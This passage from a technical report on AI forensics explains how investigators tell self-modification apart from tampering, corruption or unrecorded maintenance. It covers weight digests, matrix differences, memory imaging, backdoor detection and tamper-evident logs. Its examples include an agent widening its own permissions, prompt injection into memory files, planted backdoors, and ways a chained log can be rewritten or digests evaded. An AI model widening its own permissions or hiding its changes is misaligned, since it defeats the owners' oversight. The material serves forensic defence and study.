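# Telling self-modification from corruption or tampering in AI systems: forensic methods and their limits

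## What can change in an AI system, and what can cause the change

An AI system in use is a collection of files and running programs, any of which can change after the owners have approved the system. The change may come from the system itself, an attacker, a faulty memory chip, or an engineer who forgot to record it. AI forensics is the investigation of AI systems after an incident, and part of the work is using whatever traces remain to tell these causes apart.

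In an invented example, a retailer runs a customer-support agent on its own servers. An agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools, so it can act on files, programs and services. The retailer downloaded the model's weights, the learned numbers that determine how it turns input into output, from a public release. Its engineers then trained a small add-on set of weights on the company's own support conversations. On Monday evening the agent could look up orders and draft refunds for a person to approve. On Tuesday morning it can issue refunds alone, because a line in its permissions file has changed. An engineer checks the rest of the installation and finds that the add-on weights no longer match the approved copy. No change ticket covers either difference. During the night the agent answered customers and a scheduled maintenance job ran. Two administrators and a contractor had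 passwords that would have let them edit both files.

The engineer compared digests rather than the weights themselves. A digest is a short value that a cryptographic hash function computes from data of any length. The widely used function SHA-256 produces 64 characters whether the input is a sentence or 50 gigabytes of weights. If one bit of the input changes, so does the digest, and nobody knows a practical way to build a second file with the same digest. A digest recorded at approval can therefore serve as a baseline for the system's intended state. It gives little protection if it is stored beside the file, since anyone who can rewrite the file can rewrite the digest too. A digital signature helps because the holder of a private key computes it over the digest, and anyone with the matching public key can check it. A valid signature shows that someone with the private key signed exactly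 those bytes, but not whether that person had stolen the key or whether the file was sound when it was signed.

### The parts

A model's weights are stored in a file on disk and copied into the memory of the graphics processors when it runs, and checking one copy does not verify the other. The digest describes only the file, so it would not show a change to the weights in memory. *In-Cell Learning* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes a training method that relies on this difference. Many released models store each weight as a 4-bit code plus a scale factor shared by a block of weights, so all real numbers within an interval round to the same code. The researchers added new material to a model by moving each weight only within its interval. On an 8-billion-parameter model, all 6.9 billion weights under this constraint still rounded to the publisher's codes after each of six rounds of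 new material. The update is distributed as a separate file, so an inventory of everything loaded would reveal it, but a digest of the released file would not.

The retailer's add-on is probably a low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a set of small matrices whose effect the software adds to that of the base model. A LoRA is much smaller than the model it modifies, and anyone who can write to its folder can quickly swap it for another. Checking only the base weights would miss the swap. *FALC* (Staeves, Jaisinghani and colleagues, 2026), a catalogue of the traces that AI systems leave behind, therefore lists adaptations, base models and intermediate training checkpoints as separate items of evidence.

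The model only produces text. An ordinary program around it, called the harness, reads that text, runs any tool the text requests, and feeds the result back to the model for the next round. So when an agent "edits a file", the operating system attributes the edit to the harness or to a program the harness started. The harness usually also writes the record of the run, so the main account of an agent's actions comes from software that is itself under investigation.

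*Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems* (Gruber and Hilgert, 2026) maps the files of OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant that people run on their own machines, by comparing disk images from before and after each action. One configuration file holds the choice of model and the permissions, with older versions beside it as backups. Plain text files hold the agent's personality, instructions and memory, and several of these are included in the model's input when a session starts. Transcripts record conversations and tool calls.

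Logs can also change, often for routine reasons. OpenClaw keeps its runtime logs in a temporary folder and deletes those older than 24 hours when the logging program next starts. If the retailer had used OpenClaw, an investigator arriving on Thursday might find Monday night's logs gone even though nobody had hidden anything.

Several parties may legitimately write to an agent's memory files, so an unfamiliar line in one is not suspicious on its own. *Your Agent, Their Asset* (2026), a safety study of OpenClaw, describes how the agent updates its persistent files itself, while the owner can edit them by hand or install new capabilities from outside sources.

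### The rival explanations

Four explanations cover most of the ground.

| Explanation | Meaning | How it might have happened at the retailer |
|---|---|---|
| Self-modification | The system's own actions caused the change, permitted or not | The agent, facing a backlog of refunds, edited its own permissions file |
| Tampering | A person, or software acting for that person, made an unauthorised change | The contractor, or an outsider with the contractor's password, altered both files |
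| Corruption | A hardware or software fault caused an unintended change | A failing disk damaged part of the add-on weights |
| Unrecorded maintenance | Someone entitled to make the change made it, or a scheduled job did, and left no record | The nightly job installed a retrained add-on with new settings and opened no ticket |

The two changes may have different causes. A failing disk could easily alter some bytes of the add-on weights, but random damage would be unlikely to turn one valid permission into another. A software fault that restored an old default could do that. The retailer may have had two unrelated problems on the same night and noticed the older one only because someone was investigating the newer one.

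Innocent causes need to stay on the list during the investigation. Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026), in *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access*, similarly list a model that worked as built, with no attack, among the causes of harmful outputs, so that investigators do not assume an adversary from the start.

Some cases fit two rows of the table. *ASTELD* (2026), a classification scheme for autonomous agents, lists three ways an attacker can alter OpenClaw's personality and memory files: prompt injection (planting instructions in text the agent reads), a malicious add-on, and direct access to the files. Direct access is plain tampering. With prompt injection, the agent's own tools write the file, so the change is both self-modification and tampering. An insider needs even less skill and could just ask the agent to widen its permissions.

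### Self-modification with permission

An investigator can no longer reasonably put self-modification near the bottom of the list of possible causes, as they could have ten years ago. People now design systems to modify their own parts, and there are current examples for every part described above.

Memory changes in everyday use. According to Anthropic's documentation, its coding agent, Claude Code, starts every conversation by loading instruction files that people write and "auto memory" notes that the model writes for itself from the user's corrections and preferences.

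In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) had coding agents modify their own code, starting with one simple agent. In each round, an agent from an archive of earlier versions examined its test logs, proposed a feature and wrote it into its own code. The researchers' program tested the result and kept any version that could still edit code. After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50% of the tasks on SWE-bench, a benchmark of software repairs, up from 20%. The weights of the underlying models never changed. The archive records each version's line of descent, so anyone can look up which version introduced which edit.

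Later systems have changed which parts are open to editing. In *Hyperagents* (2026), by Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, the agents can also edit the procedure that proposes the edits, and they added persistent memory and performance tracking that their designers had not supplied. An investigator of such a system could find stores of data that no person planned. *Mendel Gödel Machine* (2026) also keeps a family tree of variants, with the source code and test results of each. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), a survey, includes an agent that rewrites its own tools while working on a task.

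AI systems began changing their own weights later. In *Self-Adapting Language Models*, Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025) had a model write its own training examples and settings. An ordinary fine-tuning step then used these to make lasting changes to the model's weights. In *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, Fan, He and colleagues (2026) removed the training step. They gave an open 27-billion-parameter model its graded answers, access to its weights through a Python session and a limited number of test runs. The best edit raised one parameter by 0.5 in every layer of a certain type, and accuracy on 490 unseen mathematics problems rose by 6.6 points.

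A second experiment by Fan and colleagues is more troubling for forensics because it left corruption and later self-modification in the same file. They overwrote eight rows of one matrix in a copy of the model with noise, which reduced its accuracy on held-out mathematics problems to zero. The undamaged model, told only that some values were corrupt, found the matrix and capped its extreme values. Accuracy recovered to 33%, compared with 58.5% for the original. The repair did not restore the original weights. The largest weight in the damaged rows was 0.071 originally, 10.1 after the noise and 0.108 after the repair. The model also capped values in 19 undamaged matrices. Somebody who later compared this copy with the baseline would find twenty altered matrices, only one of which the fault had touched.

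### Three questions

Because causes can stack up like this, a single label such as "self-modification" hides too much. It helps to ask three things separately:

1. What changed?
2. Which process wrote the change?
3. What set that process going?

Investigators can know what changed without knowing who or what changed it. The retailer's permissions file holds the same characters whether a person typed the new line, the harness wrote it or the maintenance job copied it from a template. From a mismatched digest, investigators learn only that something differs. Comparing the system's current state with an earlier record can also miss a change that was later undone. *Towards AI Forensics* (Schneider and Breitinger, 2020) describes a delivery drone whose owner alters its objective so that it drops a parcel on a person, then resets the system to hide the alteration. Similarly, an intruder who restored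 the retailer's old permissions before morning would have left at least one of the two files, and possibly both, looking correct.

Identifying the process that made a change still leaves open what prompted it. Suppose the operating system's records show that the harness wrote the new permissions line. The model may have arrived at the edit in its own reasoning about the backlog, or a customer's message may have contained a planted instruction. The agent may also have acted on a note in its memory from the week before, in which case investigators would also need to find out who wrote the note. Gruber and Hilgert trace each action back through the transcript to origins of this sort, then classify it as directly instructed by the user, derived by the agent from an ambiguous instruction, started by the agent itself, or indeterminate. Actions can remain indeterminate because some model providers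 return only a summary of the model's reasoning, and OpenClaw does not keep the full input that the model received at the time.

The self-adapting models of 2025 show why the separation matters even when nobody has done anything wrong. A routine fine-tuning job changed the weights, and text from the model determined what that job trained on, inside a loop that researchers had started. "The model changed its own weights" is a fair summary, but an investigator who looked only at the process that changed them would find a normal training run.

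Motive and access also do not prove who made a change. The contractor's grudge and password would justify checking the contractor's logins, but they would not show that the file was written during one of those logins.

Current methods answer some of the three questions better than others. Staeves and colleagues rated pairs of forensic questions and traces by whether existing techniques suffice. They judged that established techniques can determine whether someone replaced a model during deployment and which actions an AI system performed, but that linking those actions to what a user had typed needs new techniques.

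### What the investigator can reach

Dehghantanha and Homayoun argue that access shapes an investigation more than the type of system does, and they distinguish three levels:

- **White-box access** covers the weights, the training data and the pipeline that produced the model. The developer usually has it.
- **Grey-box access** covers the deployment: logs, prompts, configuration, document stores and records of tool calls, without the base model's weights or training data. A company that rents a model from a provider is typically here.
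- **Black-box access** covers inputs, outputs and outwardly visible behaviour only. An outside regulator often starts from this position.

Their example is a hypothetical financial adviser's assistant that begins to steer clients towards a fraudulent product. The model's provider can link the behaviour to poisoned fine-tuning examples with high confidence. The advisory firm can show that one suspect document alone does not reproduce the behaviour, which supports a medium-confidence conclusion. The regulator can show the harmful pattern but cannot tell whether it comes from the model or from its inputs, and learns that the provider has meanwhile updated the model.

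Investigators usually have less complete access than this. The retailer holds the base weights, the add-on and the add-on's training data, but nothing about how the public model was made. Evidence also disappears over time, and Dehghantanha and Homayoun rank it by how fast, from processor memory, which the next request may overwrite, to training data, which lasts for years. Short-lived evidence survives only if someone set up recording beforehand, and the developer holds most of the long-lived evidence. The party that first notices the harm often has trouble getting either kind.

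### AI forensics since 2019

Baggili and Behzadan (2019), in *Founding The Domain of AI Forensics*, proposed AI forensics as a field and gave it a first working definition as a branch of digital forensics concerned with failures in AI systems. They divided it into the study of training, the underlying hardware and software, the surrounding application, and the model itself. Their questions included whether a failure was malicious and who was responsible, and the possible causes they listed ranged from memory bits flipped by cosmic rays to models swapped in the supply chain. A year later, Schneider and Breitinger separated the question "did the AI system do it?" from the question "why?", and noted that owners can alter a system and that a system can also change through its own learning.

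The field has grown since then, but Dehghantanha and Homayoun still call it fragmented in 2026. They present their own procedure as a scaffold that nobody has yet evaluated across a body of real investigations. Staeves and colleagues find that most of the difficulty lies in the model, while ordinary methods mostly work on the material around it. They advise investigators to begin with documents, audit results and version histories, and often to leave the model until last. They tried their catalogue on one real case, the American investigation of the 2018 crash of an Uber self-driving test car. Most of the AI-related evidence they found in the investigation's public file was company policies and procedures.

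## Comparing the altered system with a known copy

The digest of the retailer's add-on weights no longer matches, but the engineer has the approved copy in a backup. By comparing the current file with that copy, the engineer can find out which weights changed and by how much, and often what kind of operation changed them. Most of this would be impossible without the approved copy. Edwards, McCullough and colleagues (2022), in *On Exploring the Sub-domain of Artificial Intelligence (AI) Model Forensics*, therefore recommend keeping the digests of production models in a read-only, offline database and regularly checking the active models against it.

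Matching digests show that the weights file is unchanged, but they don't rule out other causes of harmful behavior. Edwards and colleagues describe an invented case in which a hospital's classifier suddenly starts giving bad advice about surgery. In at least three of their six hypotheses, the digests would match while patients remained at risk: the model was malicious from the start but dormant, someone updated a software library, or new code garbled the patient data before it reached the model.

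### Finding where the file changed

A weights file holds many separate arrays of numbers, called tensors, each belonging to one part of the network. The 8-billion-weight version of Llama 3, an open model from Meta, has 291 of them. If the owner records a SHA-256 digest of each tensor, the list takes up about 9 kilobytes, and a later mismatch shows which tensors changed, not just that something changed in 16 gigabytes of numbers. The owner can also cut large tensors into blocks and hash each block. Smaller blocks locate a change more precisely, but the digests don't show how large it is, because flipping one bit and replacing every number both produce an unrelated digest.

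The location of the changes is evidence of their cause. If they appear in the same four matrices of every layer and nowhere else, that suggests someone merged a LoRA into the base weights, because the settings for LoRA training list which kinds of matrix to train. A single continuous stretch of altered bytes that doesn't line up with tensor boundaries looks more like a storage or copying fault, and flipped bits leave other patterns.

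Files can also change without tampering or self-modification. Every major framework has its own file format, and engineers often convert between them. Conversion can reorder the tensors or add a line of descriptive text, and either changes the digest of the whole file. If the owner computed a separate digest from each tensor's numbers alone, those digests stay the same after such changes.

Compressing a model changes its digest. An operator who wants to run a model on cheaper hardware typically rounds its weights to 8 or 4 bits, which alters nearly every number. The engineer can repeat the conversion on the approved copy, with the same tool version and settings, and compare the result's digest with that of the suspect file. If the digests match, the compressed file came from the approved weights. If they don't, the tool may just round differently on another machine, so the engineer has to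 check that each weight lies within the expected rounding error. This check is weaker because a modified model could pass it. Using the method described in the previous section, Liu and colleagues taught a model new material without moving any weight out of its rounding interval.

It also helps to know at which step a file changed. Staeves and colleagues suggest comparing the compressed model as the developer sent it with the copy that arrived on the production server.

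### Weights that changed only in memory

If a fault or an intruder altered only the weights in memory, restarting the server reloads the good file. This fixes the problem but destroys the evidence, so an operator who suspects such a change should copy the memory before restarting.

The simplest way to copy the altered system is to have it save its own state while running. *CRIUgpu* (2025) describes a tool for moving and restarting jobs that pauses a program and saves both its ordinary memory and its graphics-processor (GPU) memory. In the paper's tests, GPU memory made up over 80% of the saved data, and often over 90% for larger models. The saved state includes the weights as the model was using them. Serving software often merges matrices, splits them across processors or lowers their precision while loading, so an engineer can't check these weights by comparing their hash with that of the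 approved file. A fair comparison requires loading the approved file with the same software on the same kind of hardware, then comparing the loaded weights.

Investigators without the operator's help need to rebuild the model from a raw memory image. Oygenblik, Yagemann and colleagues (2024), in *AI Psychiatry*, did this with a system they call AiP. A GPU memory image is hard to read alone because it consists of long runs of numbers with nothing to mark where one tensor ends and the next begins. The description of the model sits in the computer's main memory. AiP proceeds in three steps:

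1. It finds the Python program in main memory and goes through the list of objects that Python keeps for its own housekeeping until it reaches the one that represents the model.
2. It reads off each layer's name and shape, searches for the matching data structures, and follows their pointers into GPU memory to collect the weights. It discards candidates with broken pointers.
3. It builds an empty model of the same shape in a new program and fills in the recovered weights.

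AiP recovered all 30 models in the test, the largest of which had 94.6 million weights, and each recovered model had exactly the same accuracy as the original. Recovery took between 74 seconds and almost six hours.

In another experiment, closer to the question of this report, the researchers let two image classifiers keep learning on new data and took ten memory images, one every five minutes. From the fifth interval to the eighth, a tenth of the incoming training data carried a hidden pattern meant to plant a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. In the models recovered from the fifth memory image, the trigger's success rate jumped from almost nothing to about 98% in one classifier and 100% in the other, and it stayed there after clean training resumed. Ordinary accuracy barely changed. An investigator with the ten memory images could date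 the change to within five minutes, but only if someone had already been taking them.

Dehghantanha and Homayoun are less optimistic and call recovery from accelerator memory largely aspirational with current tools. The two views are compatible because Oygenblik and colleagues imaged a single machine with one consumer graphics card, shortly after the model had run. A large model spread over dozens of processors in a busy data centre is much harder to recover. AiP also needs a common framework and a complete memory image, so it would not work on protected hardware that blocks memory capture.

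Two follow-up papers extend the method. *Achieving Zen* (Oygenblik, Dermendzhiev and colleagues, 2026) also recovers the program code that implements the model and uses it to identify which public model a customised one came from. It correctly identified all 21 test models, including the 8-billion-weight Llama 3. Its matching ignores the values of the weights, so it can identify a model's family but would not detect retraining. *Recovering and Rehosting Mobile Local LLM Conversations and Contexts via Memory Forensics* (Xu, Oygenblik and colleagues) describes a system that recovers deleted chats with language models on Android phones. The system takes the conversation from memory but the weights from the phone's storage, so it could not reveal changes made only to the copy of the weights in memory.

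### Signatures and lineage records

The retailer can use a digest database to check whether its copy has changed since approval, but not whether the file it approved was the one the developer published. Most public models come with a model card, which describes the training data, intended use and test results. But Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026) point out in *AI Identity* that a card gives no cryptographic guarantee that the deployed model is the one it describes.

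A signature over a model's files links them to the signer. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, released version 1.0 of its model-signing tool in 2025. The tool hashes every file in a model's folder, lists the hashes in a manifest, and signs the manifest, so checking the signature and hashes reveals if any file has been swapped. The signer can use an ordinary private key or a short-lived certificate tied to an account, with an entry in a public transparency log.

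The signature covers only the final model. *Atlas* (Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller, 2025) proposes signed records for each stage of production, from preparing the data to training and evaluation. Each record links the digests of a stage's inputs to the digests of its outputs. If the final model turns out to be bad, an investigator can follow these links back to the first stage whose output was wrong.

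For systems that are meant to keep learning, a fixed baseline goes out of date at the first update, so investigators also need a record of the updates. *AuditableLLM* (2025), a framework for language models, stores each update as an entry in a chain, with each entry including a digest of the one before. An investigator can then check whether an unbroken series of recorded updates leads from the approved weights to the current ones. If it doesn't, something changed the weights outside the recorded process.

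A complete lineage record may not reveal data poisoning by itself. In the AiP experiment with continuous learning, the backdoor entered through the normal update procedure, so a lineage system would have recorded each update accurately, with no gap in the chain. The records would still have been useful because they would have shown which batches of data arrived just before the trigger began to work.

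### Why running the training again gives different weights

Even if the retailer kept the training data and settings for the add-on, it can't easily test the maintenance explanation by rerunning the nightly job, because the new file almost certainly won't match the old one. Training usually starts from random numbers and shuffles its data, and even with both of these fixed, the arithmetic varies. Computers round after each step, so the order of a sum matters. In 32-bit arithmetic, adding 1 to 100,000,000 gives 100,000,000, so (100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 comes to 0, while (100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 comes to 1. Thousands of GPU cores add up partial results in whatever order they finish. The differences are tiny at first, but each training step builds on the last, so they can grow. Some settings force a fixed order, but they slow training and generally guarantee identical results only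 on the same hardware and software.

*Proof-of-Learning* (Jia, Yaghini and colleagues, 2021) tried to work around this problem with a method for developers to prove that they trained a model rather than stole it. During training, the developer saves the weights at regular intervals, along with the settings and a record of which data was used when. A verifier then reruns only some of the intervals, preferably those in which the weights changed most, starting from the saved weights. Rounding differences have little time to grow over a short interval, so the result should be close to the next saved copy. The verifier has to allow some tolerance, however, and *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (Fang, Jia and colleagues, 2023), by a group that includes several of the original researchers, showed that a dishonest developer can exploit it to produce records that pass.

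The method is still useful to an investigator when nobody had a reason to forge the training records. The retailer's engineer could rerun the job five times, measure how far apart the results are, and see whether the altered add-on falls within that range. If it does, the recorded data and settings are enough to explain the change. If it lies far outside, something that night differed from the records, perhaps the data.

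### The difference between two matrices

When both copies are available, the engineer can subtract one from the other. If W is a matrix in the approved copy and W′ is the same matrix in the altered copy, the difference is ΔW = W′ − W. The simplest measurement is the number of nonzero entries in ΔW, but its rank and singular values are more informative.

Any matrix can be written as a sum of simple patterns, each of them one column multiplied by one row:

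ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Here u₁ is a column vector of length 1, v₁ᵀ is a row vector of length 1, and σ₁ is the strength of the pattern u₁v₁ᵀ. The σ's are the singular values, ordered from largest to smallest. The rank is the number of nonzero singular values.

A matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, a common size in language models, has 16,777,216 values. A LoRA of rank 16 changes it by adding the product BA, where B has 4,096 rows and 16 columns and A has 16 rows and 4,096 columns. B and A each hold 65,536 numbers, so the update has 131,072 parameters, 128 times fewer than the matrix. Yet it changes nearly every value in the matrix, because each entry of BA is a sum of 16 products and hardly any of those sums will be exactly zero. An engineer who only counted changed values would find nearly 16.8 million and might conclude that somebody had replaced the whole matrix. If the engineer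 computed the singular values of the difference between the two copies, only 16 of the 4,096 would be clearly above zero.

In real files, rounding makes the rank harder to count. Many models store weights in a 16-bit format that can only represent numbers about 0.00012 apart for weights around 0.02. After someone merges the LoRA, the software rounds each new weight to the nearest such number. Changes smaller than half that spacing are lost, and the rest pick up a small error. If the errors behave like independent noise, their largest singular value is about 0.0045 in a matrix of this size. LoRA patterns much stronger than the noise still stand out, but weaker ones are hidden by it, so the engineer may count 12 or 14 when the true rank was 16.

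The table gives the expected pattern for several kinds of change to one such matrix.

| Change | Values that differ | Singular values of ΔW |
|---|---|---|
| Merged LoRA of rank 16 | Nearly all, minus those lost to rounding | 16 large ones, then a drop to the noise level |
| Training all the weights | Many or nearly all | A gradual decline with no sharp drop |
| Direct edit that adds one column-times-row pattern | Nearly all | One |
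| A single overwritten value | One | One, equal to the size of the change |
| Rounding to fewer bits | Nearly all | Many small ones, none standing out |

The retailer's add-on was never merged, so the engineer has A and B as separate files. The engineer should compare the product of B and A in each version, not the individual files, because many different pairs give the same product. Multiplying B by an invertible 16 × 16 matrix and A by that matrix's inverse can change every number in both files without changing the model's behavior. The difference between the two products can have a rank of up to 32, because each product has a rank of up to 16 and the difference can contain all the patterns of both.

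These measurements can sometimes separate overlapping changes. In the repair experiment by Fan and colleagues described in the previous section, the noise filled eight rows of one matrix, so the damage alone would give a ΔW of rank at most eight, confined to those rows. The model's repair capped extreme values in that matrix and 19 others, which would leave scattered changes to the largest entries only. An examiner could probably tell from the pattern in each matrix that two different operations had taken place.

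### Reading what the change taught the model

Rank and singular values describe the form of a change. Several groups have also tried to read its content from the weights, mostly to find backdoors.

The known copy matters a great deal to one method of detecting backdoors. *Watch the Weights* (2025) takes the strongest patterns in ΔW and flags any input whose internal signals match them unusually closely. On five models with planted backdoors, this caught every attack. When the researchers analysed the altered weights without subtracting the known copy's, detection was still perfect for two of the models but no better than chance for another.

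Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, tries to recover the trigger phrase itself. Khilar reasons that training a model to respond to a certain word must change the matrices that process words early in the network, and change them more for that word than for others. The method therefore measures how strongly the weight change ΔW acts on each of the roughly 50,000 word pieces in the vocabulary and ranks them. The raw ranking hardly works, because all training on the same base model tends to amplify the same directions. The rankings from two unrelated clean training runs had a correlation of 0.78. To correct for this, Khilar scores each word piece by how far it stands above its average in a handful of clean runs. For a model with the trigger "Quartz ledger:", the top result was "ledger".

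Khilar fixed the procedure in writing and then applied it to newly built backdoors in two models. The procedure ranked a piece of the trigger first in 14 of 14 ordinary cases. One version of the statistic falsely flagged two of six clean models whose training recipe differed from that of the comparison runs, and a corrected version flagged none. These samples are small. By the usual 95% standard, no false alarms in six tries is compatible with a true rate as high as almost 40%, and 14 successes in 14 tries with a true success rate as low as about 81%. The models were also small, with well under a billion weights, and the task was artificial.

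For the retailer, it matters whether such methods detect backdoors or only traces of training. Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, built backdoored versions of a 4-billion-weight model and translated the main patterns of ΔW into ranked lists of words. In 11 of 12 settings, a word naming the hidden behaviour ranked in the top ten. They also trained a control model for each backdoor on the same prompts, trigger included, but with normal answers. Two results that had looked like detections also appeared in the controls. In particular, the control models had learned to detect the trigger word just as strongly, although it triggered no hidden behaviour. An investigator who finds an odd word this way has found something that was in the training data, and still needs to test whether it affects the model's behaviour. The ranking result also overstates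 what an investigator could achieve in practice, because the researchers knew which word to look for.

Backdoors are also harder to detect when less of the training data is poisoned. *Weight space Detection of Backdoors in LoRA Adapters* (2026) looked at the strongest pattern in one matrix and checked how high the backdoor's output word ranked, counting 21 if it was not in the top 20. Clean adapters averaged 21.0. The average was 4.75 with 5% of the training data poisoned, 9.59 with 3%, and 20.35 with 1%, where the word was usually missing from the top 20. The paper also compared 2,104 adapters and found that the base model influenced their statistics more than any other factor, so an investigator needs clean adapters from the same base model for comparison.

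Other detectors learn from examples instead of from one known copy. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from an American government research programme, describes classifiers trained on the weights of many clean and many poisoned models. Few investigators will have such a collection for the model they are examining. Detection can also be harder in larger models. Khilar cites work on detecting poisoned adapters in which the score fell from 1.00 for models with 1.5 billion weights to 0.65 for models with 7 billion, where 1.00 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing.

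Direct edits may be easier to interpret than training because their changes are more concentrated. In *Tracing and Reversing Rank-One Model Edits*, Youssef, Zhao and colleagues (2025) studied a popular technique that rewrites a single fact in a model by adding the product of a column and a row to one weight matrix. From the edited weights, they could identify the inserted answer with over 95% accuracy without knowing what the editor had asked for. They could also reverse the edit and recover the model's original answer at least 80% of the time. These results cover only one technique, and a model that edits itself through a Python session could make less regular changes.

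All of these audits can fail against an adversary who holds the weights and prepares for the audit.

### Tracing a bad behaviour back to its training data

If training changed the weights, the next step is to examine the training data. *Poison Forensics* (Shan, Bhagoji and colleagues, 2022) describes a method that starts from a successful attack and searches for the training examples that caused it. The method groups the examples by their effect on the model's weights, then makes the model "unlearn" one group at a time, using a shortcut that avoids full retraining. If the attack still works without a group, the method rules that group out. The examples left at the end should be the poisoned ones.

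They tested the method on six types of attack on image and malware classifiers. Over 98.4% of the examples it flagged were poisoned, and it found over 96.8% of all the poisoned examples. These results are good, but they come from models much smaller than today's language models, and the method requires the complete training data and a known case of the bad behaviour. Searching a large dataset without such a case is harder. Staeves and colleagues consider manual review impossible at that scale and automatic anomaly detection still too unreliable. For large models, Dehghantanha and Homayoun describe the techniques for linking behaviour to training data as often approximate and difficult for others to reproduce. They would treat the results, like those of weight comparison, as indicators and not as proof of cause.

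This could still be decisive for the retailer. If the altered add-on was trained on support conversations that the company never had, someone must have added them to the data store, and its access logs would be the next thing to check.

### When only the outputs are available

A company that rents a model through an online service doesn't have the weights to hash or subtract, but it can record the model's answers to a fixed set of prompts and later test whether new answers come from the same distribution. Comparing single answers doesn't work because most services choose words partly at random, so the same prompt can produce different replies.

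*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) compares two collections of answers by how similar they are. If the model is the same, an old answer should resemble a new one about as much as it resembles another old one. To find out how large a gap could arise by chance, the tester can shuffle the old and new labels many times and recompute the gap each time. With about ten answers per prompt, the test had a median 77% chance of detecting changes such as compression or a different model. The researchers then ran it on 31 commercial services that offered Meta's Llama models, and 11 gave answers that differed from those of the weights Meta had released.

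Some services also report the probability of each word, which allows a far more sensitive test. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin et al., 2025) describes a method that averages these probabilities over repeated requests for a single word. The method could detect a change as small as one step of fine-tuning, at about a thousandth of the cost of earlier methods.

A positive result means that something in the service changed, which could be the weights, the system prompt, the rounding or the type of processor. A daily test with a 5% false-positive rate will also raise about 18 false alarms a year on a model that never changes. A negative result is weak evidence against a backdoor, because the fixed prompts are unlikely to contain the trigger. In Oygenblik and colleagues' evaluation of AiP, a detection method that could only query the running model missed the backdoor every time.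 Another method, which examined the recovered weights, found the backdoor in every poisoned model but also raised a few false alarms.

### The same script leaves the same traces

Suppose the retailer's engineer does all of this and finds that ΔW has 32 strong patterns, in the matrices that the company's training script always targets. A failing disk does not produce that, so the engineer can drop corruption as an explanation for the add-on and conclude that somebody or something ran the training script.

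The scheduler may have started the nightly run at three in the morning as usual, the contractor may have started it by hand an hour earlier, or the support agent may have started it through a tool for running commands. With the same data and settings, all three would produce the same kind of difference between the altered system and the known copy. The exact numbers would vary, but no more than they do between two ordinary nightly runs, so the comparison gives no reason to prefer one explanation over the others.

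The data and settings can narrow the possibilities a little. If the add-on matches a rerun on the approved data, routine maintenance becomes more plausible, although the contractor could have used the approved data too. If it learned something that the approved data did not contain, a routine run on that data can't have produced it. Even then, the engineer can't tell from the weights whether anyone meant harm. Staeves and colleagues conclude that investigators can rarely tell from a model's behaviour alone whether somebody introduced a property deliberately or it emerged by accident in training. To distinguish the contractor from the scheduler and the agent, the engineer needs a record of which process started the script that night, and the weights don't contain one.

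## How tamper-evident logs work and what they prove

The retailer's engineer will check the server's logs to find out what started the training script on Monday night. Operating systems and schedulers routinely record logins, jobs and file changes, so the logs may well show the answer. But an ordinary log is a text file, so either administrator could delete a line from it, and so could the agent if its tools can write to the log's folder.

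A tamper-evident log doesn't stop anyone from changing its entries, but a later check can reveal the change. The logger repeatedly commits to what it has written so far by computing a digest over the entries and storing it where nobody can replace it unnoticed. A successful check proves that the entries have not changed since the logger committed to them, but not that they were true or complete to begin with.

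### Four linked entries

The simplest design is a hash chain. The logger computes a digest for each entry from the entry itself and the digest before it:

hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁ ‖ eᵢ)

H is a hash function such as SHA-256, eᵢ is the i-th entry, and ‖ joins two pieces of data end to end. The first entry has no predecessor, so the logger uses a fixed starting value. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026), which describes a chained log for events such as deployment approvals, uses the word "GENESIS".

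Here is one version of what the retailer's log might contain. The digests are invented and cut to four characters.

| i | Entry eᵢ | Stored digest hᵢ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 01:52 contractor logs in | 7c1e |
| 2 | 02:05 contractor starts the training script | a94b |
| 3 | 02:41 training script writes new add-on weights | 03d7 |
| 4 | 03:00 scheduler starts the maintenance job | e5f2 |

Suppose the contractor changes "contractor" to "scheduler" in entry 2, and the engineer then recomputes the chain from the start. The first digest still comes out as 7c1e, but hashing 7c1e joined to the altered text gives, say, 61b0 instead of the stored a94b. The contractor could overwrite a94b with 61b0, but then entry 3 would not match, because the logger computed its digest, 03d7, from a94b. Correcting entry 3 moves the mismatch to entry 4. Once the contractor has replaced that digest too, no mismatch is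 left.

A chain by itself exposes tampering only by people who can't recompute it or don't bother to. The formula is public, and an ordinary laptop can recompute millions of entries in seconds. The remedy is an anchor, a copy of the latest digest held by an outside party. If an auditor at another company already holds e5f2, that one short value is enough to reveal a change to any earlier entry, because the rewritten chain will end in a different value.

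Deleting entries from the end of a log is easier than rewriting them. If the contractor deletes entries 3 and 4, the remaining two still form a valid chain. To detect such deletions, *BioFirewall* (2026), a screening system for AI agents that design genetic sequences, can check its log against an entry count and a final digest, both kept elsewhere. In the current release, one administrator controls both the log and the program that verifies it, so that administrator could rewrite the log undetected unless someone outside also held the digest.

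The person checking a log has to hash exactly the same bytes as the logger did. If a software update writes the fields of an event in a different order, the digest changes even though the event means the same, and an intact log looks forged. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (Brömme, 2026) therefore treats a fixed encoding, with rules for field order, characters and timestamps, as part of the log's security.

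### Keys that the logger throws away

Anchoring doesn't protect entries written since the last anchor. If the retailer anchors its log once an hour, an intruder who takes over the server 50 minutes after the last anchor can rewrite the entries from those 50 minutes. Forward integrity protects these entries by preventing an intruder from forging what the logger wrote before the break-in.

The best-known design dates from the late 1990s and comes from Schneier and Kelsey, in *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines*. The logger adds an authentication code to each entry, computed from the chain's digest and a secret key. It then replaces the key with the key's own hash and erases the old one:

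Kᵢ₊₁ = H(Kᵢ)

In simplified form, the procedure is as follows:

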